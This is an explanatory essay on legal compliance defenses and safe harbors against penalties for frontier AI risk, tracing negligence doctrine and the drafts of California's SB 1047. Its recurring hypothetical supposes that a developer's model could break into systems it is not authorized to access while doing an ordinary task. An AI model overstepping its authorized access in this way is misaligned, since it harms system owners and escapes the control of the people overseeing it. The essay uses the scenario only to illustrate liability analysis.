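# Safe harbors and compliance defenses against penalties for creating AI risk

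## What a compliance defense is and how it changes a penalty case

A compliance defense is a legal rule under which a company that has followed a standard, plan or procedure escapes some or all of the liability it would otherwise face. Such rules exist in fields as different as data security and securities disclosure. They have recently become a point of dispute in the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build. California and New York have passed laws that require some of those companies to publish a safety protocol, a developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. Some bills have gone further, proposing to fine developers for releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe follows. The best known is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

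Developers, safety advocates and legal scholars disagree about how much it should help a developer in a state penalty case to have followed its protocol or a recognized standard. Some think compliance should end the case, others think it should be no defense, and many think a court should weigh it with other factors.

### Penalties before harm and damages after it

A fine like the one in SB 1047 is a risk-creation penalty, meaning a civil penalty that a developer owes for conduct that creates an unreasonable risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Other areas of law have long used such penalties. Police can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road, and US workplace inspectors can fine an employer for an unguarded saw before anyone is injured. A public enforcer, usually a state attorney general, brings the case and normally has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

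When a penalty is for creating risk, the enforcer does not have to prove an injury or trace its cause. It still has to prove that the law covers this developer and this model, that the developer did the regulated act (typically releasing the model), that the act created a real chance of the kind of harm the statute names, and that the chance was unreasonable. US workplace law offers a model of how the last two points might be proved. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Legislators could copy that list into an AI statute or leave out recognition, and the choice matters a lot to a developer that overlooked a hazard.

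In an ordinary lawsuit, the accident helps show that the danger was real. If no accident has happened, an attorney general has to build the case from test results, internal messages, expert testimony and near misses at other companies, and defense lawyers will point to the lack of harm.

Damages, unlike penalties for creating risk, depend on an injury. A victim sues, proves the injury and its connection to the defendant's conduct, and recovers a sum meant to make good the loss, which after a catastrophe could be far larger than any penalty. A compliance defense may cover penalties, damages or both, and the term "safe harbor" doesn't specify which. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from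 tort suits, in which victims claim damages, over customers' misuse of their models. Other statutory liability, such as liability under consumer protection law, would remain. So if a customer used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the developer could use its certificate as a defense against the hospital's suit, but under this proposal it could still owe the state a risk-creation penalty for releasing the model. A legislature could instead shield developers from penalties and leave victims' suits alone.

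### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

The word "unreasonable" in these bills comes from negligence, the part of tort law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Negligence holds people to the caution of an ordinary prudent person, even if their own judgment is worse. The case that settled this was *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. Menlove had stacked damp hay near his neighbor's cottages. Over five weeks people warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he had insurance and said he would chance it. He cut a chimney through the stack as a precaution, but the hay ignited anyway and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he should not have to pay if he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. Chief Justice Tindal rejected that standard because it would be "as variable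 as the length of the foot of each individual".

The usual test for how much caution is required comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that sits in New York. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution when B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to require an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight,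 because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges.

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model that can operate computers by itself. While doing an ordinary task, the model might break into systems it isn't authorized to access. A program of testing and monitoring against this would cost $4 million. If the program would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, it would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so a reasonable developer would pay for it. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 million, and a reasonable developer might leave the program out.

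A tenfold disagreement about one number therefore reverses the verdict, and for frontier AI a tenfold disagreement is modest. Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions about unattended vessels and still found no general rule. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. Ball notes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. P is thus a matter of expert opinion, and B is uncertain too, because a developer may spend the $4 million on a program that does not work. B also includes whatever the public loses while it waits for a useful product. Developers' lawyers cite this unpredictability as a main reason to want compliance defenses, though scholars disagree about whether such uncertainty makes companies more or less careful.

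### What compliance counts for at common law

Even without a special statute, the common law (the rules judges have built up case by case) treats a defendant's having followed the customs of its trade or the regulations that apply to it as evidence of care, but not as proof of it.

The classic authority on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Judge Hand. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges lost two of them in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows took shelter because their masters had that morning's radio forecast or followed a master who did. The two tugs had only their masters' private radio sets, which were out of order, and sailed on. Their owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted radio receivers. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available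 devices" and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

The case is narrower than its reputation because Hand found no custom on whether tugs should carry radios. One line supplied its tugs with sets and the others left the matter to their crews. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless describes going without a radio as common practice that the court overrode. Hand wrote that when some operators have thought a device necessary, the court can simply say that they were right. His remarks on how much weight an established custom would carry went further than the decision required, although later courts have followed them. He also rejected an argument based on a federal statute about ships' radios, because it covered transmitters for calling for help and had no bearing on whether a tug should be able to hear a forecast.

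The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, takes the same position in its summary of the case law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Section 13, quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, treats compliance with custom only as evidence that conduct was not negligent. Medicine is the main exception, because professional custom there sets the standard of care. Section 16 applies the same rule to statutes, so compliance is evidence of care, but a court may still find that a careful person would have taken further precautions. Its only firm protection is that nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbade.

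Violating a safety rule affects a negligence case much more than obeying one does. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims at that type of accident and protects that class of victim. Critics have long called this lopsided. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, answers that the strong effect of violation and the weak effect of compliance follow from one principle, which is that courts defer to whatever safety decision the legislature or regulator made. Suppose a manufacturer's product creates two risks, with expected harms PL₁ and PL₂, and a regulation requires a precaution costing B₁ against the first. The regulators have decided that B₁ < PL₁, and a court will hold a violator to that decision. But they have decided nothing about the second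 risk, and the manufacturer's common-law duty covers both, so a manufacturer that complies may still have to spend a larger sum, B₂, wherever B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂.

If Larkfield were in that position, a rule requiring a $5 million test against a $30 million bioweapons risk would not cover the $10 million intrusion risk, which another $4 million in spending would remove. Where regulators have settled the whole safety question, Geistfeld thinks the same deference can make compliance a complete defense.

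Courts apply the evidence rule somewhat differently. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial partly because the trial judge had kept a school from showing the jury what was customary. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 2023 that a manufacturer in a product liability case may not present any evidence that it complied with government or industry standards. Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, puts Pennsylvania in a clear minority.

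The Restatement's commentary counts standards from private organizations as custom, and Kierans and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could already carry weight in a negligence suit. An AI developer's own protocol has a weaker claim. Geistfeld bases deference on respect for the legislature and on the greater expertise of the people who write safety rules, and neither reason applies to a plan that a company wrote for itself, unless an outside body has reviewed it. Legally, the protocol looks more like Menlove's chimney, a precaution that he chose, carried out honestly, and offered as proof that he was careful. A statute that protects developers for following their own protocols in good faith gives them a defense close to the one that failed for Menlove.

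### Seven forms of defense

Legislators can replace the common-law rule with a stronger one, or add relief that affects only the size of the penalty. The table lists seven ways to do this, starting with the one that leaves the court the least to decide. The burdens of proof shown are the usual ones, but a statute can assign them differently.

| Form | Who must prove what | What the court still decides |
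|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the duty | The developer, that its model qualifies | Whether the model belongs to the exempt class |
| Safe harbor | The developer, that it met the stated conditions | Whether it met them |
| Affirmative defense | The enforcer proves a violation; the developer then raises and proves the defense | Whether the developer's safety work passes the statute's test |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer proves the compliance that triggers the presumption; the enforcer must then overturn it | Whether the contrary evidence is strong enough |
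| Compliance as evidence only | The enforcer, from start to finish | Whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Reduced penalty | The enforcer proves a violation; the developer proves the mitigating facts | How much the developer pays |
| Time to cure | The enforcer gives notice; the developer proves the repair | Whether the repair came in time and works |

In the Larkfield example, the company published a safety protocol that tested whether its model could help with biological weapons or help human hackers, and it carried out every step. The protocol did not test whether the model would break into systems unprompted. Larkfield knew of that danger, because outside researchers had published on it and one of its own engineers had written a memo proposing the $4 million program. Larkfield released the model without the program, and no harm has occurred. The attorney general sues for a $10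 million penalty under a statute that forbids releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and the judge accepts the 1-in-1,000 estimate.

Whether an exemption applies depends on how the statute defines it. Suppose the statute exempts any model that its developer has tested and found to lack certain listed capabilities, as early drafts of SB 1047 roughly did. If the list contains only bioweapons and help for human hackers, Larkfield's tests qualify the model, so the duty never applied and the memo is irrelevant. Larkfield would not even have needed to follow its protocol after those tests. If the list includes unprompted intrusion, Larkfield has no test result for that capability, so it loses the exemption and has to defend the release on the merits.

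Under a safe harbor for developers that publish a protocol and follow it, Larkfield wins because it did both, and the judge has no reason to ask whether the protocol was any good. Critics of safe harbors have this kind of result in mind. One added condition would reverse it. If the statute also required that the developer not know of a serious danger outside the protocol, the state would win, because the memo shows that Larkfield knew of one.

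Lawyers often use "affirmative defense" loosely, and a developer usually has to raise and prove a safe harbor too. The affirmative defense ranks lower on the scale here because proving it normally involves some judgment of quality. Suppose the statute protects a developer whose protocol reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. If the standard covers unprompted intrusion, Larkfield loses. If the people who wrote the standard also overlooked the danger, Larkfield probably wins, so the outcome depends on the quality of the standard. Larkfield also bears the burden of proof, so if the experts on each side are equally convincing, its defense fails and it pays the penalty.

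A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care may add very little protection. The attorney general already had to prove that Larkfield was careless, so presuming that it was careful doesn't change who has the burden of proof. Under the federal rules of evidence, a presumption ordinarily requires the other side only to produce some contrary evidence. The memo is contrary evidence, so Larkfield would most likely lose. The presumption becomes valuable when legislators raise the level of proof needed to overturn it, for example to "clear and convincing" evidence. The state might still meet that standard with the memo, but it probably would not if Larkfield's engineers had only talked about the danger over lunch.

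If compliance is only evidence, the judge considers the protocol, the tests and the money Larkfield spent on them alongside the memo, and makes the Hand comparison on the whole record. Larkfield loses because four million dollars is far less than ten. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published on NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or government rules is evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive". A bill under which a court "may consider" a developer's protocol mostly restates the law that would apply without it, although it would guard against a judge who took Pennsylvania's view.

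When a penalty is reduced, the violation still stands, and Larkfield's record affects only the amount. The judge might lower a $10 million penalty to $6 million for a developer that tested seriously and published what it did. The memo also counts against Larkfield here, because neglecting a known danger is a common reason for raising a penalty.

The last form, a cure period, can help a developer more than its place on the scale suggests. With a cure period of, say, 60 days, the attorney general writes to Larkfield, Larkfield buys the $4 million program, and it owes no penalty. That is the same result for the company as under a safe harbor, but the public also gets the missing precaution, which the safe harbor would not have produced. The drawback is that a developer that expects a warning before any penalty has less reason to spend the $4 million until the letter arrives, and an attorney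 general who never sees the memo may never send one. Some releases also cannot be cured. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run a copy, it could not call those copies back.

If the model had broken into a hospital's systems the day after release, several of these outcomes would change. The cure period and the reduced penalty would not help against the hospital's suit, because neither affects damages. The exemption, the safe harbor, the affirmative defense and the presumption would apply to that suit only if the legislature had extended them to private claims. Otherwise, the hospital's lawyers would argue ordinary negligence, using the accident and the memo as evidence.

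## Exemptions and the standard of care in the drafts of California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Its main duties fell on developers of "covered models", which in the spring drafts meant models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or with enough computing power to perform about as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as many operations. Legislators were therefore writing rules for models that nobody had trained yet, and had to decide what a developer should show about such a model for it to be exempt.

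SB 1047's provisions on exemptions and the standard of care changed four times between March and August. The early drafts let developers exempt models they had good reason to think were harmless. The final text had no exemption, but it required less of developers and allowed fines in fewer situations.

| Version | Exemption | Test the developer had to meet | Violations that could bring a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
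| March 20 | "Positive safety determination", which developers had to consider before training | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or adopt a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | Any |
| April 16 | "Limited duty exemption", which developers could choose to claim | Same as in March | Any |
| June 5 | Limited duty exemption | "Reasonable assurance", both for the exemption and for the protocol | Any |
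| June 18 committee amendments | None | "Reasonable assurance" | Any |
| Final text, August 28–29 | None | "Reasonable care" | Those that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |

### How a developer could exempt its own model

As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March draft, a developer could make a positive safety determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had one if it could do that much damage by itself, through conduct that would be a crime for a human, or if it posed other threats of similar severity.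 In each case the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, so a model that only repeated easily available information did not count.

Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model might break into systems unprompted, would have failed this test. A break-in causing $10 billion in damage falls under the item on models that commit crimes by themselves, and Larkfield never checked its model for that.

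On April 16 the Senate renamed the determination and made it optional, changing "shall determine" to "may determine" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The old name suggested that the developer was vouching for the model's safety, while the new one described only the legal effect.

The developer decided for itself whether its model qualified for an exemption, and nobody had to approve the decision in advance. It sent its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created, in a certification under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could later challenge the exemption in court, and an "unreasonable" exemption gave no protection. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer wrongly concluded that its model qualified because it failed to take account of a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests.

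The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if another developer of a comparably powerful model, a government standards body, or a testing organization cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release. The definition did not require the other developer to have published its finding. Under a literal reading, a company could have lost its exemption over a danger that only a rival's engineers knew about, which is harsher than ordinary negligence law.

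Developers could claim the exemption before or after training. Before training there was no model to test, so the bill relied on comparison. A planned model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that was already exempt, and would have no greater general capability. The developer could also compare it with a model below the computing threshold that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities.

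Suppose Company A trains the most capable model so far, tests it and claims an exemption. Company B is a year behind and plans a slightly weaker model. B could claim its own exemption before starting and train without writing a safety protocol. Only companies at the frontier would have had to justify an exemption from scratch. Under the April rule, however, one high score on a noisy benchmark could disqualify a model that was weaker overall. The June 5 text dropped the benchmarks and required only equal or lesser general capability. This made the exemption easier to claim, and easier to claim wrongly, because a model can be weaker in general but stronger at biology. Neither version had a rule for what would happen to B if a court threw out A's exemption.

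A developer that could not claim the exemption before training could still train its model. It first had to adopt cybersecurity protections, build the capability to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. It ran those tests when training ended. If the model passed, the developer could claim the exemption, and most of the remaining duties no longer applied.

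To pass, the developer had to get a low score, leave "a reasonable margin for safety," and allow for possible changes after training, such as giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

For example, experts might consider a model dangerous once it can guide a novice through 50 of the 100 steps in making a pathogen. A developer's model could guide a novice through 20, or 35 after specialists fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen data). The bill set no number for the margin, so the developer would have to judge whether 35 was far enough below 50. It would also have to explain in its protocol how its tests allowed for the margin, and defend that choice if the attorney general challenged it.

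An exempt developer still had to report some safety incidents, such as the model acting on its own in a way that made a hazardous capability more likely to be used. SB 1047 also left other law untouched in every version from March on, so a victim could still have sued an exempt developer for negligence.

### Errors reported within thirty days

The spring drafts also protected developers that claimed an exemption by mistake. A developer that made a "good faith error" was "deemed to be in compliance" if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties for non-exempt models.

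Suppose Company B decides to train its model based on the comparison with A's. Tests in the last week of training show that B's model is far better at planning cyberattacks than anyone expected. Twelve days after training ends, B reports this and takes the model offline. It then writes a protocol, adds safeguards and restarts the model. B would owe no penalty for having trained the model without those protections.

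This provision worked as a small safe harbor combined with a time to cure, except that the attorney general did not have to send a notice first. A court would ask whether the mistake was honest and whether B reported it and stopped in time. It would not matter whether a careful company would have made the same mistake, because the bill provided that an error reported in this way did not make the exemption unreasonable. Without this clause, a company that discovered its own error would have had to choose between admitting a violation and keeping quiet.

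The protection was narrow. The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer found the error, so a company that learned of its mistake from users four months later was too late. As worded, the clause also covered only exemptions claimed before training. A developer the clause did not cover had to argue under the general rule that its exemption had been reasonable when claimed. The deadline did give developers a strong reason to test as soon as training ended, when few people outside the company would have had access to the model.

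### Why the Assembly removed the exemption

By June the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, and the Assembly had begun to amend it. The June 5 text replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with a requirement that the developer "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. It added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It also limited covered models to those trained with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices.

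The revised exemption lasted less than two weeks. For its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it and gave two reasons.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that the timing of the exemption decision created a "perpetual catch-22". It argued that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had determined that the model was exempt. The committee agreed that the rule put developers in an impossible position.

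The Chamber's complaint that developers could not get the exemption was partly wrong. Under the June 5 text, a developer could train a model without the exemption if it adopted the required protections, and could claim the exemption after testing. But before training, the developer needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would be sufficient, which meant giving assurance about a model that did not exist yet. The committee abolished the exemption but kept this requirement for everyone, so the change did not address the valid part of the complaint.

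The committee's other, more fundamental reason was that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. The committee thought every developer of a covered model should have a governance program and perform a basic risk assessment. It did not consider this much to ask, since the rules applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing power and resembled procedures those companies already claimed to follow.

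Some of the bill's supporters thought that removing the exemption raised costs without improving safety. They expected the first models above the threshold to be harmless, in which case most would have been exempt. Company B, a year behind the frontier, would now have to write a protocol, assess its model, certify its compliance every year and, under the committee's amendments, pass an outside audit from 2028. B could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but only while carrying out all the duties.

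This objection is strongest for a model that has passed good tests after training. Once specialists have tried hard to elicit dangerous skills from a model and failed, a full protocol adds little, and the money would do more good at companies with more capable models. The objection is weaker for exemptions that developers claimed in advance, because those relied on a forecast of how a model would turn out. The committee could have kept the exemption for tested models and dropped the one based on comparison. That would have addressed the Chamber's complaint about timing, but not the committee's view that every large model deserved some scrutiny.

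### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Once the exemption was gone, developers' protection depended on how strict the duty was. The committee's amendments required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophes like those on its earlier list of hazardous capabilities.

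On July 23 the AI company Anthropic sent a letter to an Assembly member proposing changes to the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that one of them was to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing the rules before any harm. In mid-August Wiener announced amendments that he said took Anthropic's concerns into account. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the wording changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

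Reasonable assurance concerns the model and requires the developer to have good grounds for confidence about how it will turn out. In financial auditing, the phrase means a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts are accurate. Reasonable care is the negligence standard and concerns the developer's conduct. Even a developer whose conduct is faultless can lack the grounds for confidence that reasonable assurance requires.

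Suppose Larkfield is about to release a second model, which is unusually good at biology. This time it runs every known test, pays two outside laboratories to repeat them, and gives a team of specialists a month to try to elicit dangerous skills. All the results fall well short of the danger level. But the specialists warn that these tests, though the best available, have underestimated what earlier models could do, and they decline to predict what a determined group could get out of this one in a year.

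Larkfield has a good case that it took reasonable care, because no further test was available and nothing it found pointed to a particular danger. It would probably fail to show reasonable assurance, because its own specialists have declined to give that assurance. It would then have to hold the model back, or limit who could use it, until testing improved, whereas reasonable care would let it release the model and leave the public to bear the remaining uncertainty.

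A court might instead decide that Larkfield fails both tests. Delaying a release is also a precaution, and if the possible loss is mass death, Judge Hand's comparison could require delay even if that loss is unlikely. Or the court might decide that Larkfield passes both, emphasizing that reasonable assurance did not mean practical certainty and accepting a long list of clean results.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about how much Wiener had given up. Calvin, writing for a sponsor that had reason to make the concession look small, presented the change as a clarification that brought the bill into line with the most common standard in tort law. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, listed the new wording first among the biggest practical changes and called it "a more relaxed standard", under which companies weigh costs against benefits and never have to prove that a model is safe. Eleveld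 and Jaisimha (2024), who founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had admired the original bill for making developers ensure that their models could not cause critical harm. In *California SB 1047*, written in late August, they argued that lobbying by technology companies had made the bill submissive to the industry it was meant to police.

The gap was smaller than those critics suggested, because both the committee's version and the final text prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. That prohibition did not mention assurance or care, and the August amendments left it in place. So if the state could prove that Larkfield's biology model posed an unreasonable risk, releasing it would be unlawful, however thorough the testing had been. But this would be hard to prove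 when Larkfield's own specialists could not say how dangerous the model was. The change in wording probably did matter in doubtful cases like this.

The August amendments also fixed most of the remaining timing problem. Developers now only had to identify a testing procedure before training, instead of naming specific tests. Before release, they had to record the actual tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

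### What a court would have weighed

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. In it the California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed that protocol
- whether the protocol, both as written and as carried out, was better than, worse than or about as good as those of companies with similarly powerful models
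- how well and how thoroughly it looked into the risk of critical harm, recorded what it found and dealt with the danger

The bill's four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care were all "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could therefore have presented a good safety protocol as evidence of care and still lost, much as it could at common law. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but would not have had to follow them.

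The list developed from a weaker provision in the April text, which required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions covering much the same considerations. The state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore the instructions. The August amendments eliminated the division and put the list into the statute, where every court would have had to apply it. The list left out one consideration from April, whether following the protocol might plausibly have prevented the harm that occurred.

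The comparison with other developers would have put pressure on the laggards, and courts could have made that comparison because the bill required companies to publish their protocols, with some redactions. But it would not have helped much against a danger that the whole industry had missed, since a poor protocol looks adequate beside equally poor ones. In that case, the words "not conclusive" would have left a judge free to find that common practice was not good enough.

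Under this list, the attorney general would probably have shown that Larkfield did not take reasonable care with its first release, the one with the ignored memo about unprompted break-ins. Larkfield followed its protocol exactly, which counts in its favor. But the protocol omitted a danger the company knew about, which counts against the protocol's quality, and the memo is strong evidence that Larkfield managed the risk poorly. Other developers' protocols might have helped or hurt Larkfield's case, depending on whether they covered break-ins.

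### Fines before anyone is hurt

Larkfield might have escaped a fine anyway, because another August amendment narrowed the violations that could bring a civil penalty. In the drafts up to June, the attorney general could seek one for any violation, although the June 5 text delayed this until 2026. The spring drafts capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The June 5 text based the percentages on the cost of computing power alone, and the final text kept that formula. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million.

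The final text allowed this penalty only for a violation from 2026 onward that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Any bodily injury or property damage from the violation was enough, even if it was not catastrophic. Nobody has been hurt in the Larkfield case, so the attorney general would have to argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss is an imminent risk, which would be hard to win. The state could also argue that "imminent" applies only to "risk", so that a threat to public safety need not be imminent. The wording allows that reading but doesn't clearly support it.

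The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction, such as an order to withdraw the model or adopt the $4 million program. The June 5 text allowed courts to issue injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but put no such condition on fines. The August amendments reversed this, attaching the condition to fines and removing it from injunctions. Calvin pointed out that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar remained high. Even so, the amendments made Larkfield more likely to be ordered to change its behavior and less likely to be fined for its past behavior.

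According to Calvin, the limit on fines was a response to worries about premature enforcement. One objection is that a fine is most useful before a disaster. After a critical harm costing $500 million or more, a developer whose victims could prove negligence would face damages far larger than a tenth of its computing bill, so the fine would add little. Before the harm there are no damages to claim, so a penalty is the main way to make carelessness expensive. thezvi called it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for after large harms and described the change as a big compromise, but still concluded that a better light-touch bill was unlikely to come along.

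The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor therefore kept only a small part of the earlier drafts' penalty for creating risk. Its limits on when the state could fine a developer probably protected companies more than its wording on reasonable care did.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, one day before the deadline given in Morgan Lewis's *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. No court interpreted "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care" under SB 1047, and the Legislature left out a general duty of care when it passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year.

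## The view that compliance should bar liability

SB 1047's final text would have let a judge weigh a developer's safety protocol alongside other factors. Some writers, companies and legislators think that gives careful developers too little protection. In their view, a developer should be able to end a lawsuit by proving that it met an agreed standard.

Ball, a policy analyst, has worked out the most detailed version of this idea. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, began as an attempt to enact something similar. OpenAI supported a liability shield in Illinois, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a federal one for developers whose tools professionals use. These proposals mainly concern damages after an injury, but the same reasoning applies to penalties for creating risk, since those also depend on what a judge later finds unreasonable.

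### Why they distrust the courts

In Ball's account, courts rarely decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, and when they do, it is late in the process. Most injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce no findings of fact and no precedent. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. If negligence suits are the main check on frontier AI, judges and jurors with no particular knowledge of AI will write the first detailed safety rules, in whichever disputes happen to go to trial. Ball worries that "one case, one court, one bad ruling" could set American developers back by well over a month in their competition with China.

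Ball also points to the 1980s, when unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. States responded by capping some damages, tightening the rules on scientific evidence, and giving defenses to some companies that had met federal standards. Ball thinks these reforms made the system more predictable. The reforms are some evidence for compliance defenses, but in those cases a federal regulator had approved the product or written the standard. No US regulator has yet done either for frontier models.

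Ball objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. He doesn't want to abolish negligence law for AI in general, and thinks it copes reasonably well with the harm that businesses and individuals cause when they use AI. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues an electric utility over what a criminal did with the power. Such basic services have so many uses that making their providers pay for misuse would make them liable for much of what goes wrong in society. Negligence law normally limits liability to harms a company could foresee, but Ball asks what harms a company that sells general intelligence could claim not to have foreseen.

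The comparison with telephones shows that an AI developer shouldn't pay for every misuse, but not that it should pay nothing after skipping a cheap safeguard. Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a company negligent, because under Hand's test it owes only the precautions that are worth their cost. A phone company can do little about fraud without listening to everyone's calls, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse certain requests and can watch for illicit use. Ball himself lists both among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. His answer is that expert bodies should decide which safeguards are worth having before anyone is hurt.

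Supporters of compliance defenses also argue that vague duties favor companies with large legal budgets, which can hire people to interpret "reasonable" and can survive a wrong guess. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade association, made a related point in April 2026, when he told Illinois senators that smaller companies struggle to keep up with a patchwork of differing state laws (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). His complaint was about the number of laws, though, so it would not apply to a single vague law.

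Ball's own account of who gets sued weakens the argument about budgets. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone, he expects the victim to sue Anthropic, the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. A lawsuit that a large company would hardly notice could still ruin a small one, so the argument has some force for ordinary AI products. It has little force for frontier models, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can afford lawyers.

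The case for a complete bar depends most on the remaining argument, which is about incentives. Most of the outside checks in these proposals are voluntary. A developer that admits auditors pays for the work, discloses trade secrets, and creates a record that a plaintiff might later use against it. Supporters think few developers will agree to that without getting something valuable in return, and protection from lawsuits costs the state almost nothing to offer. In exchange for giving up some lawsuits after a disaster, the public gets an inspection that might prevent one. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praised the resulting system as "a predictable framework that manages AI risks without stifling innovation".

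### How Ball's scheme would work

A legislature would first create a commission. In the federal version, its members might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and people from outside government whom Congress and the president appoint. The commission would license private bodies as independent verifiers based on their technical competence and independence from industry. It would have no general power to write rules, because Ball fears that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens.

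The commission would license several verifiers so that they compete. Some might specialize, for instance in open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor use or stop others from removing the safeguards. Each verifier would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer that wanted protection would choose a verifier, pass its audit, and be audited again every year.

A certified developer would then have a safe harbor against suits over customers' misuse, but would lose it if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which is carelessness far beyond an ordinary lapse. The verifier could also withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped complying. A certified developer that had merely been careless about misuse would pay nothing, because the court would not consider ordinary carelessness.

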